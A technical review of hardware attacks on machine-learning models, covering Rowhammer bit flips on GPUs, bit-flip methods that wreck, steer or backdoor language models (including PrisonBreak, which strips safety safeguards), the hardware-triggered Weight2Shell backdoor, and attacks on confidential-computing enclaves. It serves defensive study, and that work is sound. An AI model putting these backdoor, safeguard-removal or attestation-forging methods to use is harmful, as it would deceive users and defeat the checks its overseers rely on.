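In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000, after a decade of research on the memory of ordinary processors. The card's memory detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only 16 rows in each bank, or section. The researchers got past this defence by hammering at least 17 rows at once. They found eight bit flips in the four banks they tested, and each flip took at least 12,300 reads of one row between refreshes.

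The flipped bit also has to be in the memory that holds the model. The attacking program first reserved a large area of GPU memory, searched it for bits that hammering could flip, and released the block that contained one. When the victim's program requested memory for its model, the memory manager assigned it that block. The attacking program still held the neighbouring rows and hammered them. This worked because the two programs took turns on the same GPU, the memory manager reused released blocks immediately, and error correction was off.

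### Why a single bit can ruin a model

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. If s, e and m are the numbers in these three parts, the weight is normally

(−1)<sup>s</sup> × 2<sup>e − 15</sup> × (1 + m/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has s = 0, e = 14 and m = 0. Flipping one bit can do very different amounts of damage:

| Bit flipped | What 0.5 becomes |
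|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 0.002 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |

The highest exponent bit adds 16 to e, so turning it on multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. This bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, a range that covers nearly all trained weights. A layer adds up many products of weights and inputs, and the product from a single weight of 32,768 can be larger than all the others combined.

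Lin and colleagues tested this on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. They made 50 attempts with each weak bit, moving the model in memory each time so that the bit fell on a different weight, and reported the attempt that did the most damage. The table shows the results for two weak bits, one that lined up with the highest exponent bit and one with the lowest fraction bit.

| Classifier | Accuracy before | After exponent flip | After fraction flip |
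|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

The classifiers choose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1%. On average, the best of the attacker's first eight attempts, out of 50, destroyed more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

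The damage depends heavily on how the model stores its weights. The researchers could not do the same to 32-bit models because none of the flips they found lined up with the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, although they expected to find such a flip with more searching. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, and any flip leaves it between −128 and 127. Flipping the top bit, for example, turns 5 into −123. Attackers therefore usually have to choose their bits more carefully in models with 8-bit weights.

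### Wrecking a model, steering it and planting a backdoor

In the GPUHammer tests, chance decided which weight the flip hit. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which flips would be most useful, using gradients much as in the search for an adversarial example. This time the input stays the same and the weights change, from θ to θ′, with only a few bits different. The attacker's aim determines what to search for:

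| Aim | What the attacker looks for |
|---|---|
| Wrecking the model | A large loss L(f(x; θ′), y) on ordinary inputs |
| Steering it | A small loss L(f(x; θ′), t) on chosen inputs, where t is the attacker's answer, with little change on others |
| Planting a backdoor | A small loss L(f(x + δ; θ′), t) when the trigger δ is present, and normal answers when it is absent |

Wrecking a model is the easiest of the three but also the easiest to notice. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, looked for single flips that would do this to a language model without producing an absurdly large weight. A huge weight can crash the program, and a simple check of each layer's weights would find it. The researchers therefore considered only flips that kept a weight between the smallest and largest values already in its layer. They scored each weight by multiplying two numbers:

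score = |gradient of the loss for that weight| × largest change one allowed flip can make

The method scores a bit flip by multiplying the weight's gradient by the size of the change, which estimates how much the flip would raise the loss. Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1. The flip that turns 0.5 into 32,768 is not allowed because the result falls outside that range, so the largest allowed change to a weight of 0.5 comes from flipping its sign, which moves it by 1. If the gradient is 0.2, the score is 0.2. The method skips weights that cannot make the list of the 100 best candidates, which cut the number of scores calculated for one model from 14.8 billion to 15,569. It then tries the candidates one by one.

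The researchers tested seven models with between 1.7 and 14 billion weights. When the weights were in bfloat16, another 16-bit format, flipping one bit cut every model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to zero. Guessing would score 25%, so the models had evidently stopped giving usable answers. The number of such bits in each model ranged from 7 to 62 across models and tests. When the researchers attacked only 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three took between three and seven flips. These are the best results from three runs, each scored on 100 examples.

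A steered model is more dangerous to its users because it seems to work. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, made language models give chosen false answers to chosen questions using fewer than 50 bit flips. In their example, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first US president but answers unrelated questions correctly. To find the flips, the researchers raised the probability of the false answer's key words and penalised any flip that hurt performance on other questions. They also describe an earlier attack, PrisonBreak, which removed a model's safeguards against harmful requests with fewer than 25 flips.

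An attacker may be able to choose damaging bits to flip even when the victim's weights are secret. In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such bits in a public model with the same architecture as the victim. They ran ordinary text through the public model and picked the layer that most changed the spread of the values passing through. Within that layer, they ranked each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the signal it receives, then tried flipping the top bit of the highest-ranked weights. They report that the same locations remain vulnerable after a developer adapts the public model for another task. The method also avoids calculating gradients, which they estimate would take about 68 gigabytes of memory for a model whose weights take up 16 gigabytes. However, the victim's weights were only partly secret, because anyone could download the model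 the developer had started from.

These language model experiments simulated the flips by changing bits in software. They show what a flip would do, but the attacker would still have to find a memory chip with weak cells in the right places.

### Backdoors in real memory

In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by hammering real memory. They used a desktop computer and three modules of DDR4, a common type of memory, from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Every module has its own weak bits, so the researchers mapped them first. Hammering for 500 refresh cycles flipped the same bits each time.

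The operating system stores a model in pages of 32,768 bits. Hammering a page flips all its weak bits, including ones the attacker doesn't want to flip, so the researchers accounted for these unwanted flips when choosing memory pages. For each page of the model, their program ranked the available memory pages by how much their flips should help the backdoor and tested the top 20 on a copy of the model. It kept the page that raised trigger success the most while holding accuracy above a set level. The attacking program then made the operating system load the model onto the chosen pages and hammered at most 130 of them.

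The researchers attacked two small classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, that sort tiny photographs into ten categories. The trigger was a 10 × 10 pixel patch in the corner of the image. On all three modules, the altered classifiers put close to 90% or more of the images with the patch into the attacker's category. They still classified more than 83% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 90% to 94% before the attack.

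The flips account for only part of the 90% success rate. The researchers designed the patch to push the model toward the chosen category, so it worked to some extent as an adversarial example on the unaltered model. Without any flips, the patch fooled ResNet-20 in 49% of cases with 32-bit weights and 62% with 8-bit weights. On the Micron module, the flips raised these rates to 90% and 95%.

The researchers also tested OneFlip, an earlier attack designed to plant a backdoor by flipping a single bit. On real memory, other bits flipped as well. The table shows the results for VGG-16 with 32-bit weights, which had 93.3% accuracy before the attack.

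| Memory module | OneFlip: trigger success | OneFlip: accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| Micron | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| Samsung | 70.1% | 66.7% |

The new method kept trigger success above 90% and accuracy above 85% on all three. Roy and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and had an interest in the outcome, but the explanation for the difference is plausible and also applies to the simulated attacks on language models. An attack that needs up to 50 specific bits to flip, and no others, would probably be much less precise on real memory.

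The attacker in these tests could run programs on the victim's computer, had a copy of the model and had time to map the memory. Another customer on a server that runs the same model for weeks might meet these conditions. The backdoor exists only in memory, so reloading the model from disk removes it, and someone who inspects a fresh copy will find no trace of it.

Keeping models off weak memory pages reduced the trigger's success rate to that of the patch alone. But between 7.1% and 60.9% of the pages on these modules were weak, so avoiding all of them could waste more than half of a computer's memory. The researchers suggest avoiding only the worst pages, but they have not tested this against an attacker who adapts.

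### Error correction and GPUThor

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. On the RTX A6000, one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data lets the hardware repair one flipped bit and detect two, which is enough to stop the single flips used in GPUHammer. Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine learning programs, and cite a figure of 6.5% for the memory it uses. Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, and wrote in its July 2025 security notice that it "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026).

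Three flips within the same 16 bytes can defeat this scheme, because the check bits can match the pattern for a single flip elsewhere. The hardware then "repairs" a correct bit and passes on data with four wrong bits. In 2025, flips on GPUs were so rare that three within the same 16 bytes seemed very unlikely.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced far more flips than earlier attacks, which divided their reads equally between the rows next to the target and decoy rows meant to divert the memory's defence. The researchers found that the defence acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, so they could direct many more reads at the rows next to the target. With error correction off, they found 57,247 flips in four banks of an A6000, compared with 22 using the GPUHammer method.

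They then turned error correction on and hammered four banks of the A6000 again. This produced 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, and one silent error with three bit flips. A detected error of this kind stops every program on the card until someone resets it, and the attack caused about one an hour. Anyone who can run a program on such a card can therefore repeatedly stop a model that runs on it.

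Both kinds of error also allowed an ordinary program to take full control of the host computer. The attack corrupts the table that determines which memory a program may use on the GPU. After a detected error, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, which is long enough to exploit the corrupted entry. Exploiting a detected error works only if the host's IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory the GPU can reach, is turned off. The attack using a silent error worked even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

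GPUThor demonstrated crashes and control of the host, so there is still no comparable demonstration of an attacker altering a model's weights with error correction on. An attacker who controls the host may not need to alter the weights this way, because they can usually replace the model directly.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack took control of the host through any of four cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, with error correction turned on. The researchers produced bit flips on all four, but tested error correction only on the A6000, which they had in their laboratory. They rented the others from a cloud provider that did not let them turn it on. They estimate that error correction would fail about every 20 minutes on the A5000, the most vulnerable card.

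The researchers saw no flips on the cards they tested with HBM, GDDR6X or newer generations of GDDR6 memory. This does not prove that those cards are safe, because a test can miss flips that a better method would find. In the researchers' tests on the A4500, the 2025 method found only 19 flips, while a better method found 18,756. The result is still good news for owners of large models, which often run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100.

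Error correction is still worth having because it repairs single bit flips and makes the attack slower and easier to notice. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among US researchers, advises its members to keep error correction and the IOMMU on, and warns that a driver update alone will not fully solve the problem. An administrator can also watch the card's count of corrected errors for a sudden rise, but Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

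### Models that attack the device

A model file can also harm the person who runs it. The inference engine may contain memory-safety flaws, which let a malformed file make the program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. Suppose an engine calculates the memory it needs with a counter that can't go above 255. A file declares 33 entries of 8 bytes each, which need 264 bytes. The counter wraps around to 8, so the engine sets aside 8 bytes and then writes 264. The extra data overwrites whatever comes next in memory. This usually crashes the program, but a carefully made file can sometimes make it run the attacker's code.

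Real engines use much larger counters, but the same kind of mistake occurs. In 2024, Databricks reported several such flaws in GGML, the library that llama.cpp is built on, and further memory-safety flaws in llama.cpp were reported in August 2026. Many people use llama.cpp to run language models downloaded from strangers, and the engine often has access to all their files. Updating the engine fixes known flaws of this kind without changing the model.

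An update would not necessarily protect against a model with a backdoor in its weights, even if the engine reads the model correctly. In November 2026 the security company CertiK demonstrated Weight2Shell, a backdoor that activates on specific hardware. *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CertiK gave the prompt "hello Mr Andersen" to the same Qwen language model on two computers. On a cloud server with an Nvidia A100 GPU, the model returned a polite greeting. On a MacBook, it returned a request to open the Calculator app, and the software agent connected to it opened the app.

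The server and the Mac used identical weights but handled extremely small numbers differently. In bfloat16, nonzero numbers closer to zero than 2<sup>−126</sup> need a special representation, and some systems save time by treating them as zero. When CertiK doubled 2<sup>−130</sup> on each machine, the server correctly returned 2<sup>−129</sup> and the Mac returned 0.

Nobody would notice a difference this small in ordinary use, but an attacker can train a model to depend on it. Language models contain gates, values that multiply a signal to let it through or block it. A gate of exactly 0 blocks the signal, while a gate of 2<sup>−129</sup> lets through a trace that later layers can amplify. In a simplified version, multiplying by 2<sup>129</sup> over several steps would give 1 on the server and 0 on the Mac. The attacker can then use the 1 to suppress the harmful behaviour, so that it appears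 only on the Mac.

A company might test a downloaded model on its cloud servers, approve it and install it on employees' laptops. Comparing the files would not reveal a backdoor, because the laptops would have the same weights the company had tested. A signature would not help either if the supplier who signed the file had planted the backdoor. Even the prompt that triggers the backdoor on the laptops would produce a harmless reply on the server.

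To find the backdoor, testers would have to run the model on the same kind of chip as its users, with the same inference engine and settings. Compilers that rearrange a model's calculations to speed it up can also change the rounding, so the compiled version needs testing too. A developer who supports five kinds of chip, four engines and three number formats would have up to 60 combinations to check. If the backdoor also requires a secret phrase, testers using the right combination will find it only if they happen to try that phrase.

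The model in CertiK's demonstration could open Calculator only through the agent, which had permission to do so. The same backdoor in a model that only returned text to a reader could still produce a harmful answer, but it could not start a program.

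## Tests of hardware enclaves against someone who holds the machine

Putting a whole model in an enclave protects the weights from the device holder only if the holder cannot break the enclave's isolation. Phone enclaves use different hardware from server enclaves and protect against different attackers. They have also been far slower.

### Whole models in phone enclaves

Many phones contain Arm TrustZone, hardware that divides the system into two sides. The ordinary operating system and apps run on one side, and a small protected operating system runs on the other, in memory that ordinary software cannot read. Developers normally use the protected side for small programs.

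Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, measured how long a language model takes to respond when a developer simply moves it into an enclave. On a development board with a Rockchip processor, Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, took 11.6 seconds to get ready and another 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. A user would have waited almost three minutes for the first word.

Most of the delay came from running the calculations on the main processor. Phones often have a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for this work, but phone makers assign it to the ordinary side because ordinary apps need it for tasks such as improving photographs. On the researchers' board, the NPU processed prompts 12.5 times as fast as the main processor, which would reduce 164 seconds to about 13.

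Memory was the other problem, because the model takes up about 8 gigabytes and phones have at most 24. Reserving that much permanently would leave too little for other apps. Claiming it only when needed is slow because TrustZone can protect only eight regions of memory, and each must be unbroken. The phone may have to move other programs' data first, which took up to 4.2 seconds. The ordinary side also manages the phone's storage, so the model file has to be encrypted, and decrypting it took 0.9 seconds. The rest of the 11.6 seconds went to starting the inference engine and reading the file.

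TZ-LLM reduces both delays. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the system can load and decrypt later layers while it runs earlier ones. It also keeps some of the early layers in protected memory between requests. To share the NPU, the researchers put only the code that launches protected jobs on the protected side. This code is about 1,000 lines long, while the full driver is roughly 60,000. The ordinary operating system still schedules the jobs, but it cannot read their data.

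These changes cut the wait for the first token by 76% to 91% compared with the simple approach. Compared with an unprotected version that loaded the model the same way, the wait was on average 5% to 28% longer, depending on the model and task, and later tokens came 1% to 5% more slowly. If other phones give similar results, speed is no longer a good reason to leave a model outside the enclave.

The design protects the weights from a user who has jailbroken the phone, or from malware that has taken over its operating system. It does not cover physical attacks on memory, because TrustZone does not encrypt memory. Wang, Shi and colleagues also exclude side channels and assume that the protected operating system has no exploitable flaws.

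### Confidential servers and GPUs

On a server, a program called the hypervisor usually runs several virtual machines (VMs), each of which behaves like a separate computer. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP turn a whole VM into an enclave, called a confidential VM. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has.

Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the GPU. The GPU starts in a protected state and encrypts its traffic with the confidential VM and with other GPUs. It also produces its own attestation report, so a model owner checks both the VM's report and the GPU's before releasing the weights.

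The often-quoted performance overhead of under 7% comes from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which tested an eight-billion-parameter model. Later papers tested other conditions. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models under a steady stream of requests. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one GPU that switched repeatedly between models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested newer hardware.

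| Source | GPU and workload | Throughput lost to protection |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100, 8 billion weights | 6.85% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H200, same model | 8.84% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100, 7 billion weights | 15% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100, 30 billion weights | 17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100, switching between models | 31% to 41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, well-configured software | 1% to 3% |
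| Asad and Grunseid | B200, standard software | 30% to 40% |

(Two of the papers divide the difference by the protected speed, which makes it look larger. Wang, Waqas and Smith, for instance, report 17.7% and 21.1%. The table divides by the unprotected speed throughout.)

The GPU calculates about as fast as before. The slowdown comes from encrypting the data that goes in and out, which is why loading one model after another is so slow. Zhu and colleagues found almost no slowdown on the H100 with a 70-billion-parameter model, where calculation takes up more of the time.

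Asad and Grunseid traced much of the slowdown on the B200 to the commands the main processor sends to the GPU. Each command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a simulated language model, one step required about 181 commands. Sending them individually took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. Bundling them into a single package took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it. Both work for the company Confidential.ai, but they describe how they obtained the low figures, so other operators can check them.

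Users may notice the delay before an answer begins more than the loss of throughput. In tests by Wang, Waqas and Smith, the first token arrived 22% later with the smaller model and 28% later with the larger one. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity for similar systems. Even a 28% delay is tiny compared with the overhead of computing on encrypted weights, so the case for confidential servers depends mainly on whether the protection works.

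### TEE.fail: recognising encrypted data

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked confidential servers with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the server. They used it to record the encrypted data travelling in and out of memory. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

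The attack works because the encryption is deterministic, which means the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. The attacker cannot decrypt those bytes but can recognise them when they appear again.

Suppose a program in the enclave signs a message with the secret number 39, which is 100111 in binary. To save time, it processes the digits in pairs and looks up the result for each pair in a table. The attacker has already worked out what each table entry looks like when encrypted.

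| Digits | Encrypted table entry |
|---|---|
| 00 | A7 |
| 01 | 3C |
| 10 | E1 |
| 11 | 90 |

If the interposer then records E1, 3C and 90, the digits must be 10, 01 and 11, which gives the attacker the secret number. In practice, secret numbers and table entries are much longer, but the attack works the same way.

A common signature method, ECDSA, uses a fresh secret number k for every signature. If d is the permanent signing key, h is a fingerprint of the message, and r and s are the two published parts of the signature, then

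s = (h + r × d) / k

where all the arithmetic is modulo a known large number. Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to get the permanent key:

d = (s × k − h) / r

One observed signature can therefore be enough. The researchers also had to control the server's operating system, which they used to place the relevant data on the memory module they were watching, force the processor to fetch it from memory, and run the enclave slowly enough to record each step.

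They used this method to take an attestation key from an Intel server that had passed Intel's checks as fully trusted and up to date. With that key, they could sign reports stating that any program on any processor was running in a genuine TDX enclave. A model owner who relied on such a report would send the decryption key for the weights to an unprotected machine.

The forged reports also undermined attestation for Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's system relies on a confidential VM to confirm that it is connected to the GPU. Once the researchers could fake the VM, they presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, without needing to break into the GPU. They ran a language model interface this way and passed Nvidia's attestation, although nothing was running in an enclave.

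Chuang and colleagues link the weakness to a change in the design of Intel's SGX enclave. An older version, used in PCs, had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel dropped some of the older version's guarantees to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Large models need that space, but the change also made the attack possible. Intel told the researchers that it cannot fix the encryption in current processors with a microcode update, which is a change to the processor's built-in instructions.

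### DDRop: making a server accept old data

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that interferes with memory traffic, whereas TEE.fail only reads it. The parts cost $159 per set when buying ten sets, excluding labour and development. An attacker can install the board in minutes during one visit and do the rest through software, but must also control the server's hypervisor and its BIOS (the software that starts the machine).

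The attack exploits the lack of a freshness guarantee. The processor can decrypt what it reads from memory but cannot check whether the data is the latest version. If a write never reaches memory, the processor later reads the old contents and decrypts them without error.

DDR5 memory, the type in current servers, checks each command for transmission errors. If a command fails the check, the memory module discards it and alerts the processor. The interposer corrupts a chosen write command and blocks the alert, so the module discards the write without the processor detecting it.

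On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to tamper with the table that determines which parts of physical memory a confidential VM can use:

1. The attacker fills a page of memory with prepared encrypted data.
2. The hypervisor offers that page to Intel's trusted firmware as a new part of the table for a VM that the attacker owns.
3. The firmware tries to clear the page by writing empty entries, but the interposer drops those writes.
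4. The processor decrypts the old data and treats it as a valid part of the table, which lets the attacker's VM reach any address in memory.

This worked every time, and the researchers used it in two ways. First, they attacked another customer's VM by changing the setting that forbids debugging. The setting was encrypted with a key they did not have, so anything they wrote there decrypted to a random value. Each attempt had a 50% chance of turning debugging on, so it took two attempts on average. Once debugging was on, the hypervisor could copy out the VM's memory in unencrypted form. The researchers then restored the original setting, and the VM's attestation report did not change.

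In the second attack, the researchers forged their own VM's attestation by replacing its software fingerprint with that of a trusted program. Intel's firmware then signed the false fingerprint, so the signature is genuine and the attacker does not have to steal a key. TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity checks would stop the debugging attack but not this one.

DDRop also lets an attacker interfere with confidential VMs on AMD SEV-SNP, but De Meulemeester and colleagues describe the forged attestation only for Intel TDX.

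### Attacks that need no probe

In two further attacks on AMD servers, the attacker controls the hypervisor, as a dishonest cloud operator or a successful intruder would. Neither attack needs equipment on the memory bus.

*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on the start-up of AMD's SEV-SNP, when a security chip inside the processor fills in a table recording who owns each page of memory. Researchers from ETH Zurich redirected the chip's writes to a graphics card they controlled. They believe the chip reads the values back to check them. The card returned the expected values, and start-up finished normally, even though part of the real table had never been filled in.

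The hypervisor could then rewrite the table's protections. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers turned on debugging in a protected VM and read and changed its memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied the software fingerprint of a harmless VM into a malicious one, so the malicious VM's attestation reports described the harmless software.

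The attacker also needs control of the BIOS, which the researchers modified for their tests, but AMD states that SEV-SNP should protect a VM even if the BIOS is malicious. The researchers ran the attack on one processor, an EPYC 9135. They suspect that two older generations are also vulnerable but have not confirmed it.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) had also redirected traffic inside the processor during start-up, read and changed protected memory, and forged attestation. AMD had already fixed that related flaw, but Mior worked on firmware from both before and after the fix. Requiring the latest firmware therefore protects a model owner against known attacks, but not necessarily against the next variant.

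*SKYFALL*, by researchers from ETH Zurich and Google, exploits a side channel. An AMD processor finds data in its cache quickly by using a short code calculated from the data's address. Two addresses can have the same code, so the processor may briefly work with the wrong data before it checks the full address. The attacker cannot read that data directly but can learn about it from how long later instructions take.

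The researchers made a confidential VM fail to start after the processor had loaded some of the VM's saved state into the cache. They recovered values the VM had been using, including a disk-encryption key. The key would also decrypt any model weights stored on that disk. However, they had altered the test VM to pause while it was using the key. They say a real attacker could instead use an existing technique to run the VM step by step until it reached that point.

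The Hacker News reports that AMD's fixes for both attacks date from August 2026, but that AMD did not plan to send server makers the full firmware packages until November for SKYFALL and December for Mior. Customers have to wait for their server maker to supply the update, and those who rent a machine also depend on the provider to install it.

### Inferring weights from an enclave

The attacks described so far apply to any program in a confidential VM. An attacker who can read the VM's memory can copy a model's weights when the VM loads them for the GPU. The researchers demonstrated this kind of access on keys and test VMs, but did not steal a commercial model. Other researchers have tested attacks on the models.

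HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, inferred a model's weights from its encrypted memory. Like TEE.fail, it relies on deterministic encryption. A neural network writes intermediate results to the same memory addresses many times. If the encrypted bytes at an address stay the same, the value there has not changed. For example, a ReLU unit that outputs zero twice in a row leaves the same encrypted bytes both times. The pattern of changes depends on the weights, so an attacker can use it to learn about them without decrypting anything.

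The attacker in HyperTheft was the hypervisor, which could read the encrypted memory. In a dissertation on memory encryption, Wilke explains that Intel's SGX and TDX prevent software from reading encrypted memory, while SEV-SNP originally prevented it only from writing. AMD has since added an option called ciphertext hiding, which also blocks reading. Turning it on should stop a hypervisor from using HyperTheft's method, but it does not stop someone with an interposer. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a confidential VM on an AMD server with the option turned on. There seems to be no published test of whether an interposer could also collect enough data to infer a model's weights.

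A model's code can leak information even if the encryption is perfect. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack on the activation function, the step that converts a unit's weighted sum into its output. Some activation functions run different code for different ranges of numbers. An attacker who controls the operating system cannot read the enclave's memory, but can often see which pages of memory the enclave uses, and so which code ran. The attacker changes the input until different code runs, which shows that the weighted sum has crossed a known value. This gives an equation for the weights.

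The researchers report that their method beats earlier query attacks, which need around 100 queries per parameter for simple networks. But the work their method requires still grows with the number of weights. Developers can remove this leak by writing activation functions that always run the same code, as they already do for cryptography.

### Relaying an attested connection

Attestation can also fail even when the enclave and its keys are intact. A customer normally checks the attestation report while setting up an encrypted connection, then sends secrets over it. The report shows that a genuine enclave is running approved software somewhere, but the customer also needs to know that the connection ends inside that enclave.

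Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues found that remote attestation may not guarantee that a customer is connected to the enclave they checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can relay a legitimate server's attestation while redirecting the connection to a compromised machine. The customer then encrypts data for the compromised machine after checking the legitimate server's enclave. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this.

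The flaw affects products in use, including Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. In those products, it puts users' data at risk. If a model owner used the same kind of connection to deliver a decryption key, the attacker could receive the key and decrypt a copy of the weights.

Attestation identifies software, but not the machine running it or where that machine is. A thousand servers running the same approved program can all produce the same fingerprint. This is useful for a cloud service that moves work between servers, but it means that the owner cannot tell from a valid report whose building the server is in.

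### What the makers promise, and where that is enough

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that their products are not designed to prevent attacks requiring physical access, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. They had given the same answer to two earlier interposer attacks on older DDR4 memory. However, AMD released updates for another physical attack even though it considers that attack out of scope, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

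The exclusion is reasonable for a data centre with guards, cameras and strict control over who can open a server. An intruder who takes over the hypervisor remotely cannot install an interposer. A confidential VM with current firmware protects the model owner against that intruder much better than an ordinary VM does, although Mior and SKYFALL show that software attacks can also succeed until updates arrive.

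Excluding physical attacks is less reasonable if the owner wants protection from the data centre's operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that technicians and contractors can reach the servers, that someone could fit an interposer before delivery, and that a government could compel access. Cloud companies advertise confidential computing as protection against themselves, but the chip makers' security guarantees don't cover physical access, which those companies always have. A large provider would risk its reputation by attacking a customer, but an unknown company renting out a few GPUs has less to lose. Some networks accept servers from anyone whose machine passes attestation.

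A licensed model on a customer's own server is a worse case. The customer's staff control the building, the BIOS and the hypervisor, and can open the machine at any time. They therefore meet every condition for TEE.fail and DDRop, and the equipment costs less than many model licences. An enclave will stop casual copying by an administrator, but it may not stop a customer determined to get the weights.

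On a phone or an unattended sensor, the attacker has the device itself. Researchers tested TEE.fail, DDRop, Mior and SKYFALL on server processors. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of ordinary phones and laptops need not worry about DDRop, but their advice is for people protecting their own data, not for a company protecting a model from the phone's owner. With TrustZone, the weights are unencrypted in memory, so an attacker who manages to read the memory chips does not need to recognise encrypted patterns or drop writes. Reaching those chips can be difficult because phone makers often mount memory directly on top of the processor. But the attacker has unlimited time and needs to succeed only once if every phone has the same model.

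## Tests of models split between an enclave and ordinary hardware

TZ-LLM runs whole language models in a phone enclave with little extra delay, but it dates from 2026 and depends on sharing the phone's NPU. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole model inside an older enclave could be up to 50 times slower. Designers therefore tried partial shielding, which keeps only the most sensitive part of the model in the enclave. If the exposed part were useless on its own, the model owner would get nearly the security of a full enclave at nearly the speed of a GPU.

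### Five ways of splitting a model

Zhang and colleagues sorted ten published designs into five groups and attacked one from each group. They used three image networks and four image datasets, which gave 12 test cases. The table shows the attacker's average accuracy as a multiple of the average against a model that runs entirely in the enclave, so higher numbers mean weaker protection.

| Design | What the enclave protects | Copying | Membership inference |
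|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 | 1.28 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights, and the ReLU steps | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers; the others are multiplied by a secret number | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| ShadowNet | The ReLU steps; the other layers are scrambled | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 | 1.39 |

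(The paper's introduction gives 3.76 to 3.92 for copying split models and 4.24 for copying an exposed one. For membership inference it gives 1.16 to 1.28 and 1.36. The table uses the detailed results, although the 12 individual copying results for ShadowNet average about 3.98, not 4.28.)

The attacker in these tests knows which public model the developer started from. They build a copy from the victim's exposed layers and fill the gaps with the matching layers of the public model. They then send the victim's model fewer inputs than 1% of the number in its training set, and train the copy on the labels it returns. For one network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, this produced a copy with 87.6% accuracy when the enclave held only the last layer. The exposed model scored 95.9%. An attacker who started from the public model alone reached 19.9%.

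The small number of queries makes the splits look worse relative to full shielding. A device holder can query the model as often as they like, so a patient attacker could probably copy a fully shielded model with more than 19.9% accuracy, which would shrink the ratios in the table. The membership figures also have a low baseline, because the researchers' attack on a fully shielded model did no better than guessing. A ratio of 1.16 therefore means the attacker was right 58% of the time, and 1.39 means about 70%.

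The splits fail because the developer trains the whole model on private data before dividing it. Training adjusts every layer, so the exposed layers contain much of what the model learned. The shielded layers often still resemble those of the public model, so the public layers are good substitutes for them. ShadowNet scrambles its exposed layers, but the researchers used the public model to undo the scrambling and recovered 95% of the weights.

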